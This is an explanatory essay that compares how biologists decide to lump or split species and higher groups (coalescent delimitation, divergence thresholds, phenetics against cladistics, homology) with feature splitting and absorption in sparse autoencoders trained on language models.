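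This reply defends the program, but it strengthens the case against reading species directly from its output. Leaché and colleagues add an example in which two populations exchange ten migrants in each direction every generation, enough to make them one species by any definition. Gene copies from the two populations share an ancestor more recent than the original split in 62.75 per cent of cases, compared with 63.21 per cent for a single population. According to their calculations, BPP will detect even this tiny difference if given enough DNA and will favour two species, so more data makes the over-splitting worse.

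One way out is to measure how far two populations have diverged and set a threshold. Take two gene copies from population A and one from population B, and let P be the probability that the two from A meet first. P is 1/3 if the populations are thoroughly mixed and close to 1 if they separated long ago. The genealogical divergence index, which Jackson and colleagues proposed, rescales P to run from 0 to 1:

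gdi = (3P − 1) / 2

Without migration, this index equals 1 − e^(−T), where T is the time since the split in units of 2N generations and N is the effective number of breeding animals in A. Jackson and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, that an index below 0.2 indicates one species and an index above 0.7 indicates two, with values in between undecided. If A has 10,000 breeding animals, the index reaches these limits after about 4,500 and 24,000 generations of separation. If A has only 1,000, the index is 0.89 after 4,500 generations, so A counts as a species largely because its population is small.

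In *Hierarchical Heuristic Species Delimitation*, Kornai and colleagues (2024) built the index into a program that merges or splits populations step by step and allows for migration between them. They found it less prone to over-splitting. But the limits of 0.2 and 0.7 are still a convention. In *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021) object that the 0.7 limit came from a few data sets and has no basis in biological theory.

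The program DELINEATE treats speciation as a drawn-out process. It starts from a tree of populations and assumes that each separate population completes its change into a species at an average rate σ. Two populations belong to the same species if neither line has completed the change since they split. For a split *t* years ago, the probability of this is e^(−2σt). If σ is one per million years and the split happened 200,000 years ago, the probability is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.

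Biologists cannot estimate σ from DNA alone. They can borrow a value from a related group, but usually they specify which species some of the populations belong to, and the program estimates σ from those. If all of those populations belong to one species, the estimate is zero and the program lumps everything together. The estimate is infinite when each belongs to a different species, and every population then becomes a species. Sukumaran and colleagues regard it as a strength that the results depend on the investigator's concept of a species. The program can consistently apply a biologist's judgement about how finely to divide populations into species to new cases, but the biologist has to make that judgement first.

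### How dictionaries split and absorb

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates feature splitting with punctuation. A small dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation marks. The activations on commas and on question marks are similar but not identical, so a single direction reconstructs neither perfectly. A larger dictionary can have separate latents for commas and question marks. Only one of them needs to be active on any mark, so reconstruction improves without reducing sparsity. But the larger dictionary may have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the network treats all punctuation marks alike for some purposes.

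Feature absorption, in which a general latent falls silent on cases that a more specific one has taken over, is easier to miss. Cao and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name. A small calculation shows why training rewards this. Suppose the network represents "female name" as the direction (1, 0) and "Lily" as the direction (0, 1), which are at right angles. Other female names produce the activations (1, 0), and "Lily", which is also a female name, produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations exactly:

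- *Separate latents.* The latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). On "Lily" both are active with strength 1, so the summed activation is 2.
- *One merged latent.* The latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). On "Lily" only the merged latent is active, with strength 1.41, and the summed activation is 1.41.

Both dictionaries have a summed activation of 1 on every other female name, so the merged dictionary has a lower summed activation overall and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. A researcher who looked at examples of the first latent would probably label it "female names", though it is now active only on female names other than Lily. Merging also helps SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their sum, because it leaves one latent active instead of two.

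*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. The example depends on "Lily" never occurring without "female name". If it did, the network would sometimes produce (0, 1), which the merged dictionary could reconstruct only by subtracting the general latent. It cannot do this because activations cannot be negative.

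We know that the example has two features because we built it that way. Someone with only the activations could not tell this, since both dictionaries reproduce them exactly. The simulated DNA was likewise equally probable whichever populations counted as species, so it could not settle the question either. A sparsity penalty breaks the tie by favouring the sparser description, regardless of which one the network uses.

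### Eight dictionaries for one network

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would converge on a network's true features, as researchers had once hoped, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

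Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries by adding latents from the larger one to the smaller one, a technique they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent had supplied missing information, and if it got worse, the latent had mostly duplicated something already there. They could usually predict the result from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to their closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

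In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary. Adding these 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart has a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary did especially badly on text where this latent was active. It was therefore incomplete, and splitting its existing latents would not have fully fixed that.

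The other latents in the larger dictionary resembled latents in the smaller one. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in the punctuation example. Others resembled several latents at once, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues suspected that these were combinations, like the "red square" latent in the coloured shapes example. A combined latent needs less activation for the same reason as the merged "Lily" latent, even though red things and squares also occur separately.

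To look for latents that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of the large dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each direction from a list of 2,304 simpler ones, and used about four on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, but also electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the matching latent from five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The parts also resembled latents in an ordinary SAE with a small dictionary.

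These results are good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the remainder. Its size and sparsity were also choices, and other choices might have produced different parts. The direction for Einstein can share components with "scientist" and "Germany" simply because Einstein was a German scientist, whether or not the network builds its representation of him from those parts.

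Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any right units exist, and they do not claim to have found them. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In a test of how well a single latent could predict properties such as a review's sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied by data set.

### Coloured eggs and fat giraffes

If the network itself divided features at a particular level of detail, choosing a dictionary to suit the task would be a last resort. Thought experiments help here because we can stipulate how the network works and then work out which features an SAE would find in it.

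Suppose a network sorts twenty pictures into red eggs, red cubes, blue eggs and blue cubes. We could describe one of its layers with two features, one for colour and one for shape. We could also use four, one for each kind of object, or twenty, one for each picture. All three descriptions match the network's behaviour on the twenty pictures. But if a later layer uses colour and shape separately, only the two-feature description shows how the network reaches its answer. It also shows what should happen if only the colour changes.

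The longer descriptions still have uses. An engineer who has confirmed that the network handles all red eggs alike can test four cases instead of every possible picture. For some knowledge, a separate feature for each item may be the correct description. There is no shorter rule for the celebrity birthdays a network has memorised, so listing them one by one is not over-splitting.

A second imaginary network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw the picture from those numbers alone. If researchers trained an SAE on these later layers, it might well learn a latent for giraffes and another for elephants, because each request activates only one of them. A larger dictionary might add a latent for fat giraffes. Yet the later layers don't use the category "giraffe". If someone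 set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the network would draw a unicorn, even if there were none in its training data. Researchers could predict this from the list of fifty numbers but not from a catalogue of animals.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model, unlike this network, handles a vast range of tasks and usually does only a few at a time. A dictionary that has to cover all of them may not have room for a thousand animals, and so may learn the fifty numbers instead. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools. But if the result changes once the dictionary is large enough to list the animals, the fifty numbers depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose as well as on the network.

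The right grain can also vary within one network. The early layers of the animal network process the word "giraffe" and may well have a feature for it. An SAE latent with the same label in the later layers does not show that those layers have the feature too.

### Can better training find the right grain?

Ordinary training rewards splitting and absorption, so researchers have tried to change what it rewards. Jin and colleagues add a penalty for latents that point in similar directions. Their method works on a whole batch of inputs, whereas the usual sparsity penalty treats each input separately.

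The "Lily" example shows how the method works on a batch of nine ordinary female names and one "Lily". The summed activation over the batch is 11 with separate latents and 10.41 with the merged latent, so the usual penalty is lower for merging. The new penalty uses each latent's strength over the batch, which is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. It adds the strengths of a latent and its nearest neighbour and multiplies the total by the square of their cosine similarity. The separate latents are at right angles, so their penalty is zero. The merged latent has a similarity of 0.71 to the general one, so the penalty is 0.5 × (3 + 1.41), or about 2.2. If the researchers give this term enough weight, the separate latents have the lower total penalty.

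Jin and colleagues tested the method on several language models. In their main experiments, it reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Of the methods they compared, only the Matryoshka SAE reduced them further, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Their proof that the method discourages absorption assumes that the general feature is strong enough on inputs where the specific one is absent. This condition held for 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

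The method assumes that distinct features are nearly at right angles and that similar directions are redundant. But if networks store features in superposition, some distinct features may overlap, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could suppress these. To set the penalty's weight, they tried five values and chose the largest that did not harm reconstruction. This is a sensible engineering rule, but it does not show that the network divides its features at the same point.

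The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues arranges latents in a hierarchy, in which each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. A "Lily" latent under "female names" therefore could not be active in place of its parent. Training also requires the upper levels to give a rough reconstruction on their own, which encourages them to learn general latents. The program moves inactive latents to new parents during training, so the grouping depends partly on the data.

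Cao and colleagues found that being active together is not enough to make one latent a special case of another. A latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, so the political latent was its child by the usual test. They therefore also required the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. The Tree SAE learned many more pairs that met both conditions than other SAEs did. However, this comparison uses the same definition that guided the Tree SAE's design, and Cao and colleagues report that some pairs still fail the second condition.

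A Tree SAE will produce a tree whatever the network is like, because training determines only the tree's contents, not its form. The researchers choose the number of levels, and each latent can have only one parent. A detector for left-facing dog heads would therefore have to go under either dogs or left-facing things.

Scores for splitting and absorption cannot show that either remedy has found the right grain, because they already assume which latents ought to be whole. Experiments that change the network's activations provide better evidence. Jin and colleagues' SAEs did better than most of the alternatives on two benchmarks that test whether removing a few latents affects only the intended property. On a third benchmark, which tests control over single attributes such as a place's continent, they did about as well as SAEs without the new penalty. The first two results suggest that the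 network uses some of the divisions the method restores, though the third gives no further support.

### Variation without gaps

Splitters and lumpers both assume that there are separate things to count, but some variation in nature has no gaps. Biologists call a gradual change in a trait across a species' range a cline. Animals from the two ends of a cline may look like different species, even though there is no point between them where one form gives way to the other.

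*Phylogenetics in space* describes evidence that coalescent methods over-split geographically widespread species. Leaché and colleagues simulated a simpler case, with a chain of four populations in which neighbours exchanged migrants, and a fifth population that had branched off from one end and become isolated. BPP strongly supported five species. When they applied the divergence index step by step, the four linked populations merged into one. Whether the fifth counted as a separate species depended on which of the two population sizes they used in the formula. One gave an index above 0.7, and the other gave an index in the undecided range.

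Networks can also represent things that vary continuously. Researchers call a curved set of activations that does this a feature manifold, and the simplest example is a circle. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which the activations for the days of the week formed a cycle when reconstructed from a group of GPT-2 latents. In a related case, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 divide the full circle of orientations among several neurons.

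Suppose a network represents an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1. Each SAE latent has a single direction, so the SAE has to place latents around the circle like the numbers on a clock face. The table shows the worst case, a point halfway between two neighbouring latents. The SAE can use one latent and accept an error, or use both and reconstruct the point exactly.

| Latents around the circle | Squared error with one latent active | Summed activation with two latents active |
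|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 1.005 |

Each doubling of the dictionary improves the result, though by less than the last, so a larger dictionary will tend to divide the circle more finely. No row gives the correct number of features. The network has one quantity, the angle, which the latents divide like marks on a ruler. Someone who counted eight features would be describing how the dictionary divides that angle.

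The days of the week are a less clear case, because there really are seven of them. A network might store seven separate items that happen to lie on a circle, or it might use the circle itself, for example by rotating two-sevenths of the way round to find the day two days after Friday. Researchers could test this by moving the activations part way round the circle and checking whether the answers shift as they would if the network used rotation. A list of the texts that activate each latent would look the same in both cases.

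### What would count as a fact about grain

A count of species or features reflects more than a convention if it stays the same when the convention changes. Suppose biologists calculated the divergence index for hundreds of pairs of populations and found that every value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would then give the same species, so biologists would not have to justify choosing 0.7. The undecided range exists because some real pairs have values inside it.

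Varying the dictionary size allows a similar check. If a network had a fixed stock of separate features, we might expect the reconstruction error to fall until the dictionary contained them all and then level off. Leask and colleagues found that the error kept falling with each doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The network might have more features than their largest dictionary had latents, but the error would also keep falling if the SAE were splitting manifolds into pieces or creating latents for combinations of features.

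Geometry can rule out some divisions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets an SAE can separate from the rest. In an SAE with ReLU latents, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a general concept is a disc and a special case is a smaller disc at its centre. No single latent can isolate the centre, but several latents can be placed so that they are all active together only there. No set of latents can isolate the remaining ring in this way, because if they are all active throughout the ring, they are also all active in the centre. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting cannot always separate a specific concept from the rest of a general one, however large the dictionary.

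The most direct evidence about whether to lump or split is how the network uses a distinction. Suppose one later part of a language model predicts a space after any punctuation mark, and another predicts a capital letter after a question mark but not after a comma. The network then uses both the general category and the finer one, so a dictionary with only a general latent would miss a distinction the network makes, and one with only narrow latents would hide what the marks have in common. A latent for commas in legal documents may be different. If no later part of the network treats those commas differently from others, the split reflects a pattern in the text, not a distinction the network uses, even if every large SAE learns it.

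Facts of this kind can show that a split goes too far or that a lump hides differences, but they do not necessarily single out one level of classification. Biologists can measure how often reticulated and northern giraffes interbreed and still disagree about whether they are two species. Similarly, a researcher who knows that a network uses both "comma" and "punctuation" cannot run another experiment to determine which is the real feature.

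## Should organisms be grouped by overall similarity or by common descent?

A crocodile looks much more like a lizard than a pigeon. Crocodiles and lizards both have teeth, walk on four legs and warm themselves in the sun. But crocodiles share a more recent common ancestor with pigeons than with lizards. A biologist placing crocodiles in a larger group has to decide whether similarity or ancestry matters more, and studying their anatomy further will not settle the question.

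From the 1960s to the 1980s, biologists argued over this choice so fiercely that historians call the episode the Systematics Wars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) describes three camps. Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity, and cladists by common descent. Evolutionary taxonomists, whose approach was the established one, used ancestry but also considered how far a group had diverged from its relatives. Pheneticists and cladists both complained that this approach left too much to the judgement of eminent specialists.

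A small example shows how the methods can disagree. The table records seven characters, which are traits that vary between organisms, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

| Character | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Pigeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-chambered heart | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening in the lower jaw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keel on the breastbone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
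| Toothless beak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm blood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Grouping by similarity

Phenetics began with outsiders who found taxonomy hard to follow. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, traces it to three groups that independently published the founding papers between June 1957 and July 1958. One founder, Robert Sokal, had trained in statistics and worked among traditional entomologists at the University of Kansas. He bet these colleagues that mathematical methods could classify organisms better than they could. Charles Michener, the department's authority on bees, supplied data on 122 characters of 98 species, and thought the resulting classification slightly better than his own.

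Another founder, the microbiologist Peter Sneath, wanted to know how many species there were in a little-studied genus of bacteria. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls finding very little logic in how taxonomists made classifications. The hardest problem was how much weight to give each character, and Sneath decided to weight them all equally. A character seems important because many others correlate with it, and counting all the characters already takes this into account.

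Sokal and Sneath set out the full procedure in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963):

1. Choose the specimens. Each could be an individual, a species or a larger group, and the procedure is the same in every case.
2. Record as many characters as possible. Leave out any that follow logically from others, such as "has four legs" when the number of legs is already on the list.
3. Code the characters as a table of numbers.
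4. Calculate a similarity score for each pair. The simplest score, called simple matching, is the number of characters on which two specimens agree divided by the number compared.
5. Join the most similar pair into a cluster. Work out its average similarity to everything else, join the next most similar pair, and continue until a single branching diagram contains all the specimens.
6. Read the groups from the diagram, and use them to identify new specimens.

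The lizard and the crocodile match on five of the seven characters, so their similarity is 5/7. The similarity is 2/7 for the crocodile and the pigeon, and 0 for the lizard and the pigeon. The procedure joins the lizard with the crocodile first, then adds the pigeon at an average similarity of 1/7. The salamander is in the table for the cladists to use. If we clustered it too, it would join the lizard before the crocodile did, because the table omits all the characters that separate lizards from salamanders, such as the membrane around a lizard's embryo.

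The evolutionary taxonomist George Gaylord Simpson described similar steps in 1961, but expected taxonomists to do them with a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Sokal and Sneath required each step to use only the output of the previous one. Anyone using the same table and program would then get the same groups, whatever they believed about evolution.

Sokal and Sneath also needed a reason to expect different tables to agree, and they took one from genetics. They assumed that most genes affect several characters, that most characters depend on several genes, and that no large class of genes affects only one kind of character, such as skeletal or behavioural ones. Almost any large set of characters would then be a fair sample of the whole genome, and the similarity score would stabilise as the sample grew. If two organisms would agree on 70 per cent of all their characters,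 and the characters are independent, the typical error of the score is about 17 percentage points with seven characters and about 5 with 100.

This argument gives phenetics something definite to estimate, the overall match between two genomes. It also means the groups depend on theory. The procedure doesn't use ancestry, but the reason for trusting it depends on claims about how genes produce characters.

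### Grouping by descent

The German entomologist Willi Hennig published the cladistic approach in 1950, and it became widely known after an English version appeared in 1966. Hennig mainly argued that only some similarities are evidence of close kinship. Lizards and crocodiles both lack feathers, but so do salamanders. All three could have inherited this lack from a distant ancestor they share with pigeons, so it is no reason to group lizards with crocodiles.

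The procedure, including a rule for conflicting evidence that later cladists made precise, runs as follows:

1. For each character, decide which state is ancestral and which is derived, meaning newly evolved within the group under study. A common way is to look at a relative outside the group. Here the salamander has a 0 throughout, so 0 is taken as ancestral and 1 as derived.
2. Set aside the ancestral states that animals share, and the derived states that only one animal has.
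3. Group together the animals that share derived states. In the table, the crocodile and the pigeon share two and no other pair shares any.
4. If characters conflict, prefer the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. This rule is called parsimony.
5. Name only groups that consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Biologists call such a group monophyletic, or a clade.

We can check the result by counting changes. If crocodiles and pigeons are closest relatives, the four-chambered heart and the jaw opening each evolved once, in their common ancestor. The pigeon's other five traits also evolved once each, which makes seven changes. If lizards and crocodiles are closest relatives, the heart and the jaw opening must each have evolved twice, or evolved once and then disappeared from lizards. That makes nine changes, and pairing the lizard with the pigeon also takes nine.

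The five traits found only in the pigeon add five changes to every tree, so they cannot help us choose between the trees. The phenetic calculation uses the same table, but there these five traits decide the result because each counts as a match between the lizard and the crocodile.

Cladistics also changes which groups biologists may name. The traditional group "reptiles" contains lizards and crocodiles but leaves out birds, although birds descend from the same ancestor. Biologists call a group paraphyletic if it leaves out some descendants of its common ancestor. A group such as "flying vertebrates with four limbs", which puts birds with bats, is polyphyletic, because its members evolved flight separately. Cladists reject both kinds of group. On their view, birds are dinosaurs, and since dinosaurs are reptiles, birds are reptiles too.

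Some taxonomists insist on clades because the members of a clade share a stretch of history that no other organism shares. All mammals have mammary glands because their common ancestor did. No ancestor unique to the group explains what all reptiles except birds have in common, because their common ancestor also gave rise to birds.

A cladistic tree records the order in which lineages split but not how much each one changed afterwards, so the example's tree does not show that pigeons have changed more than crocodiles. According to Hull's *The Limits of Cladism* (1979), cladists chose to represent the order of splitting because they could discover it with reasonable certainty and show it clearly. They argued that biologists could not establish other features of evolutionary history well enough to build a classification on them.

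### Mayr and Simpson's middle position

Evolutionary taxonomists thought this discarded too much information. Simpson and the zoologist Ernst Mayr agreed that classification should take account of descent, but they also wanted it to show large changes in how animals live. Mayr accepted that birds descend from reptiles and that crocodiles are closer to birds than to lizards, but he placed birds in their own group, equal in rank to the reptiles, because they had acquired many new adaptations. He kept crocodiles with the lizards because they had retained the reptilian way of life. Mayr called such a group a grade.

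In the example, Mayr's grouping matches the pheneticist's, but for a different reason. The pheneticist counts five matches between the lizard and the crocodile. Mayr would treat the pigeon's feathers, wings and warm blood as parts of one way of life, and would judge the change large enough to deserve a separate group.

Such groups are useful for some purposes. An ecologist estimating how much food an animal needs will do better to group crocodiles with lizards than with pigeons, since a warm-blooded animal burns far more energy for its size. But it is hard to decide how much change is enough to justify a separate group. Bats also acquired wings and a new way of life, but taxonomists left them among the mammals. Mayr and Simpson relied on experience to decide, and Simpson openly regarded taxonomy as partly an art. Two experts could therefore disagree with no way to settle the matter, just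 as a lumper and a splitter could.

### What counts as one character?

Pheneticists had removed the expert's judgement from the middle of the process, but they still needed some at the start to decide what counted as a single character. Feathers, wings and a keeled breastbone all help a pigeon to fly. If a taxonomist recorded them as one character, "equipped for flight", the table would have five characters. The lizard and the crocodile would agree on three and the crocodile and the pigeon on two, so the lizard and the crocodile would still be grouped together, but by a smaller margin. If the taxonomist also counted the beak and warm blood as part of the same adaptation, only three characters would be left. The crocodile would then agree with the pigeon on two and with the lizard on one, so it would be grouped with the pigeon instead.

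The rule against logically connected characters does not prevent this. Bats have wings without feathers, so wings and feathers are logically separate characters even though they evolved for related reasons. Sokal and Sneath defined a unit character as one that could not be divided further within a given study, and they accepted that the list of unit characters would change with the technique of observation. According to Sterner, biologists still have not worked out what makes a good character.

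Weighting has a similar effect. If the heart and the jaw opening each counted for more than two and a half times as much as any other character, the crocodile would be grouped with the pigeon. Equal weighting avoids arguments about which characters matter most, but it is still a choice of weights, and splitting one character into three triples the weight given to that part of the animal.

The pheneticist's best reply is that such choices matter in a table of seven characters but should average out in a table of hundreds. This would be right if taxonomists drew their characters fairly from a fixed population. Sokal and Sneath thought the genome was such a population, but in 1963 they could rarely observe genes directly. A taxonomist who measured 100 features of the skull still had a poor sample of the genome.

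The cladistic result in this example is less sensitive to how we divide the pigeon's characters. If we treat its five unique traits as one, the totals fall from seven and nine changes to three and five, and the tree that joins crocodile and pigeon still needs two fewer. But cladists also have to decide whether the heart and the jaw opening are one character each. Most of the theoretical work on both sides of the dispute concerned how to turn the table of characters into a tree, although the systematist Brent Mishler has estimated that researchers spend less than 5 per cent of their time on that step and 95 per cent on the table itself.

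### Do different characters give the same groups?

The genetic assumptions behind phenetics could be tested. If every large set of characters is a fair sample of the genome, a classification based on an insect's larvae should agree with one based on the adults, which biologists call congruence. In 1963 F. James Rohlf compared larval and adult classifications of the same mosquito species and found only partial agreement. This counted against the strong assumption that no class of genes affects only one class of characters, since larvae and adults live in different places and natural selection can change one without changing the other.

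Cladists then used congruence to compare their method with phenetics. In 1978 Mary Mickevich tested eight methods on nine data sets, dividing the characters in each set into groups such as body form and proteins, and reported that cladistic classifications were more stable than phenetic ones across these groups. Randall Schuh and John Polhemus reached a similar conclusion in 1980 from a study of bugs. Rohlf and Sokal objected to the design of these studies and Donald Colless to their execution, and none of the three could confirm the advantage for cladistics. The exchange ran through several rounds of reanalysis. It is fair evidence that both methods gave different results with different characters, but weak evidence that one method was better.

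A later case shows that cladistic methods can also group distant relatives together because they look alike. Two cladistic studies of lace bugs, a family of small insects, relied on the elaborate shapes of the adults and contradicted the traditional classification. When *Do larvae evolve the same way as adults in Tingidae* (2004) added characters from the larvae, the results supported the traditional classification. Complex shapes seem to have evolved from simple ones several times among the adults, which made some distant relatives look closely related.

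Even if one method always produced more congruent classifications, that would not settle the dispute, because pheneticists and cladists want their groups to represent different things. A method could consistently represent the wrong one. For example, separate comparisons of skin, teeth and blood temperature might all place crocodiles with lizards, but a cladist would reply that all three reflect ancestral similarities.

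### How convergence misleads

Pheneticists had good grounds to object that people can observe similarity but have to infer descent, and can infer it wrongly. The main danger is convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolve the same trait separately. For example, if we add a mouse to the table, it shares a four-chambered heart and warm blood with the pigeon. Anyone who assumed that both traits were inherited from a common ancestor would count them as evidence that mice and pigeons are close relatives.

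In 1982 the palaeontologist Brian Gardiner argued on cladistic grounds that birds and mammals were each other's closest living relatives. Gauthier, Kluge and Rowe (1988), in *Amniote Phylogeny and the Importance of Fossils*, tested how much such conclusions depended on using only living animals. With living animals alone, the most parsimonious tree put mammals next to the group containing birds and crocodiles. When they added fossils, mammals moved to the outermost branch, separate from all living reptiles and birds. The early fossil relatives of mammals lacked many of the traits that modern mammals share with birds, which suggests that the two lines acquired those traits separately.

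Pheneticists also accused cladists of arguing in a circle, because cladists build a tree from inherited similarities but need a tree to know which similarities are inherited. Hennig called this back-and-forth "reciprocal illumination" and defended it as ordinary practice, in which researchers repeatedly check the parts and the whole against each other and correct both. This defence works best when some of the evidence is independent. If twenty characters support one tree and only one supports another, that one is probably convergent, and a biologist can look for further signs that it evolved twice.

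DNA later provided a large body of such evidence. Natural selection has little effect on many positions in the genome, so similar ways of life should not make unrelated species alike there. In 1967, for example, Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash built a tree from a single protein that placed turtles closer to birds than to snakes, a result they listed as an anomaly. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most large genetic studies have since placed turtles next to the group that contains birds and crocodiles.

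DNA brings a convergence problem of its own, because each position has only four possible letters. In the simplest model, which assumes that every letter changes into every other at the same rate, the probability that two sequences still match at a given position is

P(match) = 1/4 + (3/4)e^(−4d/3)

where *d* is the average number of changes per position since they separated. With *d* at 0.1 the sequences match at about 91 per cent of positions. As *d* grows the figure falls towards 25 per cent and stays there, since a quarter of positions will match by luck.

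The evolutionary biologist Joseph Felsenstein proved in 1978 that chance matches can make parsimony produce the wrong tree. If two lineages that are not closely related evolve much faster than their relatives, they will arrive at the same new letter by chance at many positions. Parsimony will treat these matches as shared derived states, and adding more DNA will make the wrong tree seem better supported.

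Most biologists now use methods that allow for chance matches between lineages. Maximum likelihood, for example, uses a model of how DNA changes to calculate how probable the observed sequences would be on each possible tree. It then chooses the tree and model settings that make those sequences most probable. A model with realistic rates predicts that fast-evolving lineages will match by chance, so those matches have little effect on the choice of tree. The drawback is that the result depends on the model. Descent is harder to establish than similarity, as pheneticists argued, but it has not remained too uncertain to use, as they expected.

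### Did the cladists win?

Cladists largely won the argument over how to name groups. When biologists today name a group above the level of species, they almost always mean a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. They also now start from a tree of descent when they want to explain why a trait occurs where it does.

The historian Beckett Sterner and the palaeontologist Scott Lidgard argued in 2018 that histories of the period had paid too much attention to a few quarrelling theorists and too little to what systematists did from day to day. They point to two other changes, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that spanned the rival schools: the growing use of mathematics and computers, and the arrival of molecular data. In Sterner and Lidgard's account, the schools shared many steps of their calculations and borrowed from each other throughout, so it is misleading to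 treat them as separate systems of which only one could survive.

Pheneticists and cladists shared some of their methods. Joseph Camin and the pheneticist Robert Sokal published one of the first parsimony programs in 1965. In 1970 James Farris, who became a leading cladist, offered a different method as a better solution to the same computational problem. Both schools began with a table of characters and ended with a branching diagram, and systematists still work this way. Pheneticists also developed a clustering method for measuring similarity. Biologists now sometimes use the same calculation to reconstruct descent from DNA, with the branches representing ancestry. This works if all the lineages have changed at roughly the same rate.

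Phenetics also survived better in some fields than in others. Microbiologists welcomed it, botanists used it to some extent, and zoologists seldom used it. Bacteria leave few fossils and have little anatomy to compare, so before DNA sequencing, bacteriologists had very little evidence for classifying them by descent.

Felsenstein has suggested that the argument about classification stopped mattering much. Once biologists had reliable trees, they could use them directly in their explanations and leave others to decide which branches to name. This division of labour is sensible, but it is possible only where there is a tree of descent.

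### What makes two parts the same part?

Both procedures assume that taxonomists can match the parts of different animals. To record that a pigeon has a wing where a lizard has a front leg, a taxonomist must already regard the two limbs as versions of the same part. In 1843, before Darwin published on evolution, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". After Darwin, biologists explained this sameness by inheritance from a common ancestor. Similarity that arose by convergence is called analogy.

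Whether two parts are homologous depends on how we describe them. The wings of a bird and a bat are homologous as forelimbs, since both animals inherited forelimbs from a four-legged common ancestor, but not as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. The eyes of an octopus and a human are also convergent. Both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, but the nerve fibres in an octopus run behind the retina, while those in a human run across the front and leave a blind spot where they pass through it.

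Body parts do not reproduce, and each embryo builds its limbs afresh. An account of homology based on common ancestry therefore has to explain what continues from one generation to the next. The evolutionary biologist Günter Wagner proposed that the answer lies in development. He distinguishes a character's identity, such as being a hind wing, from its state, such as being large or small. Different genes may control identity and state.

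Insect hind wings, for example, vary widely in form. In flies they have shrunk to small knobs that help with balance, in butterflies they are broad and patterned, and in beetles they are thin membranes folded under hard forewings. In all three groups, the gene *Ultrabithorax* is active in the hind wings and inactive in the forewings. When researchers disable it, a fly grows a second pair of forewings in place of the knobs, and a beetle grows a second pair of hard wing cases. Butterfly hind wings that lose the gene's activity take on forewing patterns. The gene seems to determine whether a wing becomes a forewing or a hind wing, while other genes determine what a hind wing looks like in each species.

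DiFrisco, Love and Wagner (2020) develop this idea in *Character identity mechanisms*. A character identity mechanism is a set of interacting causes in development that gives a part of an organism its identity. It lies between the early signals that start the part's development and the later genes that give it a particular shape. The signals and genes can change during evolution while the mechanism remains recognisable. On this account, two parts are the same if they depend on the same mechanism, which biologists can trace through the tree of descent. The proposal adds a causal test to the historical one, since researchers can disrupt a suspected mechanism and see whether the part loses its identity.

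One objection is that homologous parts can develop in quite different ways. An embryonic newt forms the lens of its eye from the outer layer of the head, but an adult newt that loses a lens grows another from the edge of the iris. Defenders can reply that only the mechanism in the middle has to stay the same, and the regrowing lens uses many of the same regulatory genes as the embryonic one, including *Pax6*.

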